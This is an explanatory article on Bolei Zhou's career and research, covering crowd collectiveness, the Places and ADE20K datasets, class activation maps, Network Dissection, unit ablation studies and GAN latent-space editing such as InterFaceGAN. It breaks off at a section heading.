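# Bolei Zhou: career and research from MIT to Hong Kong and UCLA

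## Education and early work on crowds and scenes (2006–2015)

Bolei Zhou is a computer vision researcher who works on programs that extract information from images and video. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2018. According to his CV, he taught at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) from October 2018 until December 2021 and has been at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) since January 2022. Other researchers know him mainly for two image collections, Places and ADE20K, and for methods for examining the internal workings of neural networks trained on such collections.

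### Networks, units and feature maps

Most of that work concerns convolutional neural networks. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. A convolutional network slides a filter, a small block of numbers called weights, over this grid. At each position, the program multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. One filter's sums across the whole image form a grid called a feature map. Zhou's papers call such a filter a unit.

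Each layer has many units, and the filters of each later layer run over the feature maps of the layer before, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The network that Zhou used in 2014 had 96 units in its first layer, each with a 55 by 55 map. Its last pooled layer, pool5, had 256 units with 6 by 6 maps. Two more layers of 4,096 units each then fed a final layer that scored every category.

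A network learns its filters during training. The weights start out random, and for each image the program compares the network's scores with the label a person gave it, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the right score. After millions of images the answers are often correct, but the network that produces them is still only millions of numbers. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and why it gives a particular output. Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2018), cites the safety of networks in driving and medical diagnosis, and the biases networks may carry, as practical reasons to care about interpretability.

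### From Shanghai to MIT

Zhou came to vision from biomedical engineering, which he studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from 2006 to 2010. His undergraduate thesis was on a model of motion perception. In his second year, he read Antonio Torralba and Aude Oliva's work on the "spatial envelope", which he later counted among the first few vision papers he read. Torralba and Oliva became his closest senior collaborators at MIT.

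From 2010 to 2012, Zhou took an M.Phil. in information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) under Xiaoou Tang, with a thesis on crowd behaviour in videos. He stayed on in the university's Multimedia Laboratory until May 2013 and started his doctorate at MIT that August, with Torralba as his adviser. Oliva, who studies human vision and cognition, sat on his thesis committee and worked with him on several of the main projects in his doctorate.

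Zhou's CV from the end of his doctorate lists summer internships at Microsoft Research Asia in 2013, eBay Research Labs in 2014, and Facebook AI Research in 2015 and 2016. He worked on subjects ranging from how users migrate between online communities to answering questions about pictures. His student fellowships included one from Microsoft Research Asia in 2011, the MIT Greater China fellowship in 2013, and a Facebook fellowship for 2016–2018.

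### Measuring how much a crowd moves as one

The best example of the Hong Kong work is a measure of "collectiveness", the degree to which individuals in a crowd move as a unit. Earlier studies scaled each individual's velocity to an arrow of length one, averaged the arrows and took the length of the result. This method fails when two lanes of pedestrians walk in opposite directions, because the arrows cancel and the result is close to zero, however orderly the lanes are.

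Zhou, Tang and Wang (2013), in *Measuring Crowd Collectiveness*, instead started by comparing each individual with its K nearest neighbours. The similarity between two neighbours is the correlation of their velocities, with negative values set to zero. Individuals far apart may be heading in different directions and still belong to the same movement, as at the two ends of a curving stream of people, so the method connects them through chains of neighbours. It multiplies the similarities along each chain and adds up the products over all chains of a given length. If W is the matrix of neighbour similarities, the sums for chains of length *l* are the entries of the *l*th power of W.

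Long chains are a nuisance here, because their number grows exponentially with length and they would swamp the short ones. The remedy is to weight chains of length *l* by z to the power *l*, where z is a small number. If z is below 1/K, the infinite sum converges and has a closed form:

Φ = (1/N) eᵀ[(I − zW)⁻¹ − I]e

Here Φ is the collectiveness of the crowd, N is the number of individuals, I is the identity matrix and e is a column of ones. With the values used in most of the experiments, K = 20 and z = 0.025, Φ ranges from 0 to 1.

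After testing their measure, Φ, on simulated particles, Zhou and colleagues compared it with human judgement on 413 video clips from 62 crowded scenes. Ten people rated the collective motion in each clip as low, medium or high, giving each clip a total between 0 and 20. These totals correlated at 0.78 with Φ and 0.69 with the older measure, averaged velocity. Φ was only slightly better at separating high from low clips (95% against 93% at best), but its advantage was larger between medium and low clips (79% against 71%), where one would expect averaged velocity to be less reliable. One clip that the raters scored at 14 had a Φ of 0.66 and an averaged velocity of 0.19.

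The measure depends on accurate motion tracking. Raters gave one clip 18 out of 20, but Φ was 0.20 because the tracker had lost the movement. The method also worked outside human crowds. In recordings of a *Bacillus subtilis* colony with 200 to 400 bacteria in each frame, Φ correlated more strongly with the number of bacteria than the averaged velocity did (0.59 versus 0.21). Crowding is known to promote collective motion in bacteria, so this result supports the measure.

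### Places

At MIT, Zhou turned to scenes, meaning whole environments such as a kitchen, a campsite or a conference room. Convolutional networks had recently made great progress at naming objects, thanks in large part to ImageNet, whose standard training set has over a million labelled pictures. In *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database*, Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2014) suspected that scene recognition lagged because pictures of single objects were the wrong training material, so they built an equivalent database for scenes.

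They took their list of categories from SUN, an older and much smaller scene collection. They combined each category name with 696 common adjectives to make queries like "messy kitchen" or "misty coast", and sent these to Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr. The adjectives increased the number and variety of the results. The team downloaded over 40 million images, then removed duplicates and any that were small or colourless.

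Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then looked at each image and answered a question such as "Is this a living room?" In the first round the default answer was No, so workers had to actively pick out the good images. The images they picked went through a second round in which the default was Yes, so workers had to pick out the bad ones. Each batch of 750 images came with 60 more whose answers were already known, and Zhou and colleagues discarded any batch in which the worker got fewer than 90% of those 60 right. This left 7,076,580 images in 476 categories.

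They also tested whether Places was varied as well as large. Workers saw pairs of images from three collections and picked the pair that looked most alike. The workers chose a pair from SUN 50% of the time, from ImageNet 33% and from Places 17%.

The team trained a network, Places-CNN, on about 2.4 million of the images in 205 categories. It classified 50.0% of test images correctly. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, with a simple classifier added to sort its outputs into scenes, reached 40.8%. MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (May 2015) put human accuracy at about 80%, since people disagree about scene labels.

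That comparison is a little unfair to ImageNet, because only Places-CNN had adjusted all its layers to the task. Zhou's thesis includes a fairer one, in which he froze networks of both kinds, trained the same simple classifier on the outputs of each, and tested them on eight other datasets. With AlexNet, a common network design, training on Places gave 56.1% accuracy on the scene collection SUN397, against 42.6% for ImageNet. On Caltech256, a set of objects, Places gave 46.5% and ImageNet 67.0%. Places was therefore better training data for scenes, but not in general. A larger network trained on both sets of categories together had the highest average over the eight datasets.

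The enlarged 2017 version contained 10,624,928 images. The number of categories fell to 434 because the team merged some that people could not reliably tell apart. The team had also used a trained classifier to suggest new categories for images left over from the earlier rounds, and workers then checked the suggestions.

### ADE20K: a label for every pixel

A scene label such as "bedroom" describes the whole picture, but doesn't record that the room contains a lamp or where the lamp is. ADE20K, which Zhou and his collaborators published in 2017, provides this detail for a much smaller number of images (20,210 for training, 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing). Every region has an outline and a name. Many objects also have labelled parts, and some parts have parts of their own, such as the rim of a car's wheel.

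One expert annotator did the labelling, rather than crowds of paid workers as for Places, because there was no fixed list of object names to hand out. The annotator added names as new things turned up and had to keep the whole list consistent. The annotator outlined an average of 29 segments per image, while two outside annotators with experience of such work outlined 16.

Zhou had the annotator label 61 of the images again six months later to check for consistency. The two versions agreed on 82.4% of pixels. The disagreements were split almost evenly among differences in outlines, differences in object names and objects missed in one of the rounds. This makes small differences between programs on this dataset less meaningful, at least where they depend on exact names and outlines.

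### Objects that nobody had labelled

Before ADE20K existed, Zhou used a smaller set of fully labelled images from SUN to study what Places-CNN had learned. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), presented at a conference in May 2015, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found that many of the network's units had come to respond to objects, even though its only training labels were scene names. The network could instead have learned to tell a bedroom from an office by texture, layout or fragments that mean nothing to a person.

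A first hint came from removing parts of images. The researchers started with a correctly classified image and repeatedly deleted the region whose removal lowered the score least, until the network misclassified the scene. The last version it classified correctly contained roughly the minimum needed to recognize the scene. For bedrooms, the bed remained in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. For bookstores, a bookcase remained in 96%.

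This shows which objects matter to the final answer, but not whether any single unit responds to them. To test this, the researchers ran about 200,000 images through the network and kept those that activated each unit most strongly. They then made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11-by-11-pixel patch covered in a different place. If covering a patch changed the unit's response a lot, that patch mattered. The researchers mapped these changes, centred the maps on the point of strongest response, and averaged them over the images to find the region the unit actually uses. This region was far smaller than the network's wiring allows. In pool5, a unit can draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the measured width averaged 72 pixels.

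The team used these regions to cut out the part of each image that had activated the unit. Mechanical Turk workers saw the 60 strongest examples for a unit, named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. The team also planted three images that did not belong, to check that workers were paying attention. When comparing levels, Zhou and colleagues counted only units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, which was about 60% of the units in each layer.

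Units in deeper layers responded to higher-level concepts. Torralba told MIT News that more than half of the units in the first layer responded to lines or simple colours. Object detectors became more common in later layers, and in pool5 the team counted 115 of the 256 units as not detecting objects, which leaves 141, or 55%, that did. Although the ImageNet network was trained on object names, it had fewer object units than Places-CNN and more that responded to parts of objects. The ImageNet network needed to recognise parts of dogs to tell breeds apart, while Places-CNN needed to recognise whole objects, such as beds, to identify scenes such as bedrooms.

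Several units often responded to the same kind of object. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people at various scales or doing various things, and six to lamps, each to a different type. In the ImageNet network, fifteen units responded to dogs.

The network had mostly learned the objects that help to tell scenes apart. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency in the SUN images, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most useful clue.

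Each unit's label came from its 60 strongest responses, so a unit called a lamp detector might also respond, more weakly, to many other things. The researchers therefore also used the pool5 units to mark out objects in the labelled SUN images, and many of them did well. For the units that did not seem to detect objects, they suggested that training might have been incomplete, or that the units might encode textures and parts that work alongside the objects. Torralba said of some of these units, "we just don't know what they are doing". He added that they might respond to pieces of the world that have no name, which a method that asks people for names would tend to miss.

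The method was also hard to apply to newer networks, because people had to look at every unit and these networks had over a hundred layers. Zhou gave this as the reason for replacing the human labellers with an automatic procedure, which became Network Dissection.

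## Explaining what vision networks see: the MIT doctorate (2015–2018)

Before Network Dissection, Zhou worked on the narrower problem of finding which parts of an image led a network to a given answer. His solution was the class activation map (CAM), a heat map of the image regions that raised the score for a given class.

### Class activation maps

The network that Zhou studied in 2014 ended in large layers that mixed the responses from every position in the image, which made it hard to tell how much each position contributed to a class's score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) replaced these layers with global average pooling, which other researchers had introduced to prevent overfitting. It reduces each feature map in the last convolutional layer to its average. The final layer then scores a class by multiplying each average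 by a learned weight and adding up the products.

Let f_k(x, y) be the response of unit k at position (x, y), and w_k^c the weight that connects unit k to class c. The paper works with the sum over positions instead of the average, which changes only the scale. The score for class c is then

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c Σ_x,y f_k(x, y) = Σ_x,y Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

The two forms are equal because the order of addition does not matter. The inner sum on the right is the class activation map:

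M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y)

Adding up the map over all positions gives back exactly S_c, so the map divides the whole score among the positions.

Suppose there are two units, each with a 2 by 2 feature map. Unit A responds to dog faces and unit B to grass, and their weights for the class "terrier" are 2 and −1.

| Position | Unit A | Unit B | Map for "terrier" (2A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 |
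| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The network's own calculation, 2 × 5 − 1 × 4, also gives 6. Nearly all the support for "terrier" comes from the top left, and the grass at the bottom right counts against it. Another class has different weights, so its map of the same picture is different. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

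Zhou and colleagues tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet pictures, although their networks had learned only from class names. They kept the region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The benchmark allowed five guesses per image, and a guess counted only if its class and box were both right. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet, failed on 37.1% of the test images. AlexNet, trained with hand-drawn boxes, failed on 34.2%.

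The paper calls this surprisingly close, but AlexNet was a weaker network. GoogLeNet failed on 26.7% when trained with boxes, about ten percentage points less than the 37.1% when trained without them. The 37.1% also depended on a rule for combining tight and loose boxes, which the researchers chose because it worked well on the validation images. Without that rule, the figure was 42.9%.

The boxes were good enough to help with other tasks. On a dataset of 200 bird species, a classifier using the network's features was right 63.0% of the time on whole images and 67.8% of the time when each image was cropped to the box from its map. Cropping to boxes drawn by people raised accuracy to 70.5%.

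CAM worked only on networks with this ending, and rebuilding a network that way usually lowered its classification accuracy by one or two points. AlexNet's top-five error rose more, from 19.5% to 26.3%, but the researchers brought it down to 20.9% by adding two convolutional layers.

The other limit was that a classifier needs only enough evidence to tell one class from another, so if a dog's head is enough, the map may leave out its body. Average pooling helps a little because each additional part of the object that the network detects raises the average, whereas maximum pooling counts only the strongest point. In the ImageNet test, GoogLeNet's localisation error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with maximum pooling.

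### Grad-CAM and the re-evaluation of localisation methods

*Grad-CAM* (2016) removed the first limit by replacing the weights with gradients. As Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, the program calculates how much the class score would change if a unit's response changed slightly, averages this over the unit's feature map, and uses the average in place of w_k^c. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In a network built for CAM, the gradient at every position is w_k^c, so the two methods give the same map, except that Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero.

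Grad-CAM works with ordinary classifiers and with networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them. Its heatmaps are still coarse, because the last convolutional layer has few spatial positions. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes, so they can be weak where the score has levelled off, even if the evidence there is important.

Many researchers tried to remove the second limit, often by hiding the most distinctive part of an object during training so that the network had to use the rest. They reported large gains, including a rise on the bird images from 49.4% with CAM to 62.3% in the share of pictures with both the right species and a good box.

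Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that most of this progress was illusory. Developers had tuned their methods on images with known object locations, which the task is supposed to exclude, and had chosen the cut-off for drawing boxes in different ways. Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five later methods, using the same tuning images for all and the best cut-off for each. CAM averaged 63.8% across three datasets and three architectures, and the best later method scored 0.2 points higher. On a revised measure, CAM came first with 61.2%, followed by a method with 60.9%, in a table reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

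The same tests also raised doubts about the whole approach. A map that always pointed to the centre of the picture, with no learning, scored 52.3%. A simple network trained directly on the tuning images, only five or ten per class, scored 75.7%. Choe and colleagues concluded that anyone who has even a few labelled locations should probably train on them. A longer follow-up, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), recommends the original CAM when none are available.

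Choe and colleagues also explained why class names alone cannot be enough. Photographs of ducks show water more often than they show ducks' feet. Water is therefore better evidence for "duck" than feet are, so a map that reflects the evidence correctly will include the water and miss the feet. This is a fault in a tool for finding ducks, but it is useful to someone who wants to know why a classifier labeled an image "duck", because it exposes a shortcut that may fail when a duck is on land.

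It therefore seems fairer to judge CAM as an explanation than as an object finder, but researchers have not agreed on how to do that. Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on such maps and found that the papers used different protocols to measure faithfulness to the network, localisation and human trust. Critics also still complain that CAM highlights mainly an object's distinctive parts, and *Region-CAM* (2025) responds by trying to cover more of the object.

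### Network Dissection

A class activation map shows where the evidence is in an image, but not what the network detected there. Zhou returned to studying individual units to find that out. He worked with David Bau, a labmate in Torralba's group, and the two are listed as equal contributors on *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). Their method names each unit using a large collection of images that people had already labelled, instead of having people name the units as in 2014.

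This collection, Broden, merges ADE20K with four other datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

The program runs all of these images through a network and records each unit's feature maps. For each unit, it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the responses exceed across all positions in all images. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image and keeps the pixels above the threshold, producing a mask that shows where the unit responded most strongly.

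It then compares the unit's masks with the labels for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of pixels in both the mask and the label, divided by the number in at least one of them. If a unit's mask has 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150, and they share 50, the union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 and the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. The actual calculation adds up the intersections and unions over the dataset before dividing. The unit receives the label of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

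Two masks of 100 pixels each would pass that low cut-off with an overlap of only eight pixels. The cut-off is low partly because the unit's mask is small by design. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the mask covers 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if the whole mask falls on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

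They also had workers on Mechanical Turk check the labels. The workers looked at the image patches that most activated a unit and judged whether a phrase, from either the program or a person, described most of them. The table gives the results for AlexNet trained on Places, counting only units for which people had found a valid description. The journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, adds the breakdown by type.

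| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Object | Human labels approved | Automatic labels approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

The program did best in the last layer, where objects dominate, but people still rejected 29% of its labels there. It can only choose labels from Broden's vocabulary. In one case, people saw windows, but the program chose the texture "chequered".

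### Rotating the units

The labels might still not mean that individual units are special. The 256 responses at one position form a point in a space with 256 axes, one per unit. Perhaps any direction in that space, not only the axes, would match some concept. Earlier researchers had reported no difference between single units and random mixtures of them.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the old units. A rotation loses no information because it can be undone, but the number of different concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. The original units were therefore much easier to name than random mixtures of them.

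Zhou and colleagues then checked that a network could use the rotated responses. They retrained the upper layers of AlexNet on the responses with and without rotation, and got 51.7% accuracy with it and 51.9% without. Two networks can thus be almost equally accurate while one is far easier to interpret, so accuracy is a poor measure of interpretability.

### Which networks are easier to interpret

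Zhou and colleagues compared networks by counting the concepts for which each network's last convolutional layer had at least one detector. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tended to detect more concepts, but the networks also differ in their number of units, and VGG came first when the researchers divided the count by that number. Training on Places produced more detectors than training on ImageNet, as in the 2014 study.

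Widening the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units and switching to global average pooling produced many more detectors, while accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

The team also dissected networks that had learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or adding colour to black-and-white pictures. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

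Retraining could also change what a unit responded to. When the team retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still responded to the same concepts. One of the others switched from white dogs to waterfalls, which have a somewhat similar colour and texture.

Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each layer's responses, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but made the network less interpretable, considerably reducing the number of detectors. The researchers suspected that the technique lets training rotate the axes more easily.

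### Do single units matter?

A unit may match a concept without contributing much to the network's answers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this at the AI company DeepMind by ablation, which means forcing a unit's output to zero and measuring the damage. They scored each unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

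where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest its average response to all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, removing more selective units tended to do less damage (a correlation of −0.43), though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units "may be misleading". They added that their result might not apply to units selective for features, such as wheels or snow, because they had measured selectivity only for classes.

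That June, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it would affect overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A fall of 0.2 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so it can hide large losses in a few classes.

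When the researchers removed a waterfall unit, accuracy on the class "waterfall" fell by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. Removing selective units lowered overall accuracy less than removing other units, but it lowered accuracy more on the class that depended on them most.

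The worst-affected of 365 classes will show some drop by chance after each ablation, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues ran the same search on random directions in a rotated space and found smaller drops, so chance cannot explain the whole effect, but it probably inflates the individual figures.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), including Zhou, addressed this problem in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They used the training images to choose the important units and other images to measure the damage. Their VGG network had 512 units in its last convolutional layer, including detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

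For the class "ski resort", the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy in telling ski resorts from everything else, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

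Removing the 20 most important units barely changed the network's accuracy over all 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for other classes. After the 20 most important units for a class were removed, accuracy on that class averaged 53.0%, while removing the other 492 units lowered accuracy on that class by only 3.6 points.

The units that best matched a concept were important to many classes, which partly reconciles the two sides. A snow detector helps with several kinds of scene, so it can be easy to name and important without being very selective for any one class. Morcos and colleagues had not measured this kind of feature selectivity. Bau and colleagues also extended the method to image generators, the subject of Zhou's next period.

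Ablation shows what a trained network uses, but not what it needed to learn. To test the latter, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and sometimes do better without it. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter in the first rounds of training. So a network does seem to rely on its bed unit, but it might do just as well if it had never developed one.

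### Units with more than one meaning

Another objection is that one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Network Dissection found examples of this. One unit in GoogLeNet responded to both horses and dogs, which have something in common, but another responded to white ellipsoids and jets. The method gives each unit only its best-matching label, so the count omits any other meaning. It also considers only the strongest 0.5% of responses, which may make a unit look more selective than it is.

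One response is to look for better components than single units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) sets out a common framework, with sanity checks, for testing the labels researchers give units. It defines units to include combinations of neurons and the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate a layer's responses into interpretable components. The rotation experiment showed that single units are easier to name than random mixtures, but carefully chosen mixtures might be easier still.

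### The thesis

Zhou completed his thesis in May 2018. His committee members were Torralba, Oliva and Bill Freeman, another computer vision researcher. The thesis begins with Places and ADE20K, then covers units, Network Dissection and class activation maps, and ends with a network that recognises actions in videos from the order of a few frames.

Critics often call neural networks "black boxes" because they have millions of unexplained parameters. Zhou responded that people can name many of a network's individual units and use them to explain a particular prediction. He reasoned that a network that recognises images as well as people do has probably learned to separate the underlying factors in them, and that the central question is whether those factors mean anything to people. His own rotation experiment is a reason for caution, since good performance did not guarantee units that people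 could name.

Because he was concerned about safety and bias, Zhou argued that the lack of interpretability "greatly limits" the wider use of complex models. His thesis experiments used everyday photographs and videos, not safety-critical systems.

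## Image generators and a first research group at CUHK (2018–2021)

After his doctorate, Zhou stayed at MIT as a postdoctoral associate from May to September 2018, working on visual navigation in simulated environments. In autumn 2018 he returned to CUHK, where he was an assistant professor in the Department of Information Engineering until December 2021. Much of his new group's work was on networks that generate images.

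### From recognising images to making them

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and the images gradually become more realistic.

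The face generators that Zhou's group studied used latent vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector is a point in the latent space, and a small step in that space usually changes the image slightly. But training does not assign a meaning to any of the 512 numbers, so the generators have no built-in control for age or smiling.

A network can often recognise a bedroom by detecting the bed. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) pointed out in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* that to draw a bedroom, a network must also produce a room layout, the other objects, the lighting and the colours. Zhou and his students moved beyond the question he had studied at MIT and asked what a generator had learned about these things, and whether people could use that knowledge to control the picture.

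### GAN Dissection

David Bau led the first of these studies at MIT, with Zhou among his co-authors. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) adapted Network Dissection to generators of indoor and outdoor scenes. Generated images have no human labels, so a second network, trained on ADE20K, marked the objects in them. The researchers then compared each unit's feature map with the marked regions. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes and colours, with an IoU of 0.34.

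A match does not prove that the unit produces the table. To test that, the researchers forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, or on, by setting them to a fixed high value. They measured the average causal effect of a set of units on an object c as

δ = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

where s_c measures how much of the object is present, x_on and x_off are the images with the units on and off, and E is the average over many images and positions. A search then found the units with the largest joint effect.

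In a network that generates images of conference rooms, turning off 20 of a layer's 512 units removed most of the people. Turning off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggested that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned to treat it as a fixed part of the scene.

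Turning units on had equally uneven results. The same 20 "door" units produced doors whose size and style suited each building, but no doors in the sky or on trees. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal in those places, but the researchers could not explain how.

The method could also repair images. In about ten minutes, a person could find 20 units that were active where images had visible flaws. Turning them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Turning off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. People preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time. But the researchers had selected images that strongly activated the faulty units, so these figures describe the generator's worst output rather than its average.

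### InterFaceGAN

Switching units on or off works well for objects that occupy one region of an image, such as trees, but age affects a whole face. Yujun Shen, Zhou's doctoral student, therefore looked for attributes in the latent space. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, called InterFaceGAN.

They first generated 500,000 faces from random latent vectors. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, scored every face for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used 70% of these to fit a linear support vector machine, a standard method for finding a flat boundary between two groups of points. Here the points were the latent vectors, so the boundary for age separates vectors that produce older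 faces from vectors that produce younger ones.

Let n be the boundary's normal, an arrow of length one at right angles to it. The signed distance of a latent vector z from the boundary is nᵀz. To edit the face, the program moves the vector along the normal and runs the generator again:

z' = z + αn

The distance rises by α, because nᵀn = 1. If the attribute's score is λ times the distance, the score rises by λα. A negative α makes the face younger instead. The generator does not change.

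The table shows how well the boundaries classified faces generated by Progressive GAN. The "clear cases" are the 6,000 extreme faces the researchers held back, and the next column covers the other 480,000. The last two columns come from the journal version, *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), for which the researchers scored 2,000 faces before and after editing. A positive change in gender means the face became more male.

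| Attribute edited | Accuracy, clear cases | Accuracy, other faces | Change in its own score | Largest accidental change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% | 0.53 | Age, −0.09 |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% | 0.60 | Gender, −0.07 |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% | 0.50 | Gender, +0.35 |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% | 0.59 | Age, +0.20 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% | 0.24 | Gender, +0.37 |

The boundaries separated extreme faces almost perfectly but were much less reliable on ordinary ones. Some of the errors may come from the scoring network, which supplied the labels and is unreliable on ambiguous faces. Glasses are rare in these images, so always answering "no glasses" might do about as well as the 80.1% reported for eyeglasses.

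Editing pose or smile had few side effects, but adding glasses raised the "male" score more than the glasses score. Shen and colleagues traced this to the training photographs, in which older men were more likely to wear glasses. The generator reproduced this correlation, and the boundaries reflected it.

### Separating entangled attributes

The angle between two normals indicates how far the attributes are entangled. For age and gender, n₁ᵀn₂ was 0.49, so a step of length 1 along the age direction also moved the vector 0.49 along the gender direction. Shen and colleagues removed this component by projection, replacing the age direction n₁ with

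n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

In a two-dimensional example, the gender direction might be (1, 0) and the age direction (0.49, 0.87). Subtracting 0.49 × (1, 0) from the age direction leaves (0, 0.87), which is perpendicular to the gender direction, so moving a vector along it doesn't change the vector's distance from the gender boundary. In the researchers' example pictures, people grew older without becoming more male. Applying the same procedure to two directions at once added glasses while largely preserving age and gender.

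Projection did not always help. StyleGAN, a newer generator, first converts the latent vector into a second one that gives cleaner control. In this second space, the normals for age and glasses were already almost at right angles, so projection changed very little, and making a face older could still add glasses. Geometrically independent directions can therefore still have linked effects on the image.

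Large edits also made a face look like a different person. This happened when an edit moved a vector more than 5 units from a boundary, farther than nearly all random vectors lie. Even with ordinary edits, a face-recognition network measured differences in identity, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.24 for smiles and 0.61 for gender with Progressive GAN, and 0.21 and 0.40 with StyleGAN's second space.

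Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which finds a latent vector that the generator can use to reproduce the photograph. The results were poor with Progressive GAN, which tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones. StyleGAN did better, but the more faithful of two inversion methods took about three minutes per image, and the faster one, which took less than a tenth of a second, lost more detail.

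### Checking which concepts a generator controls

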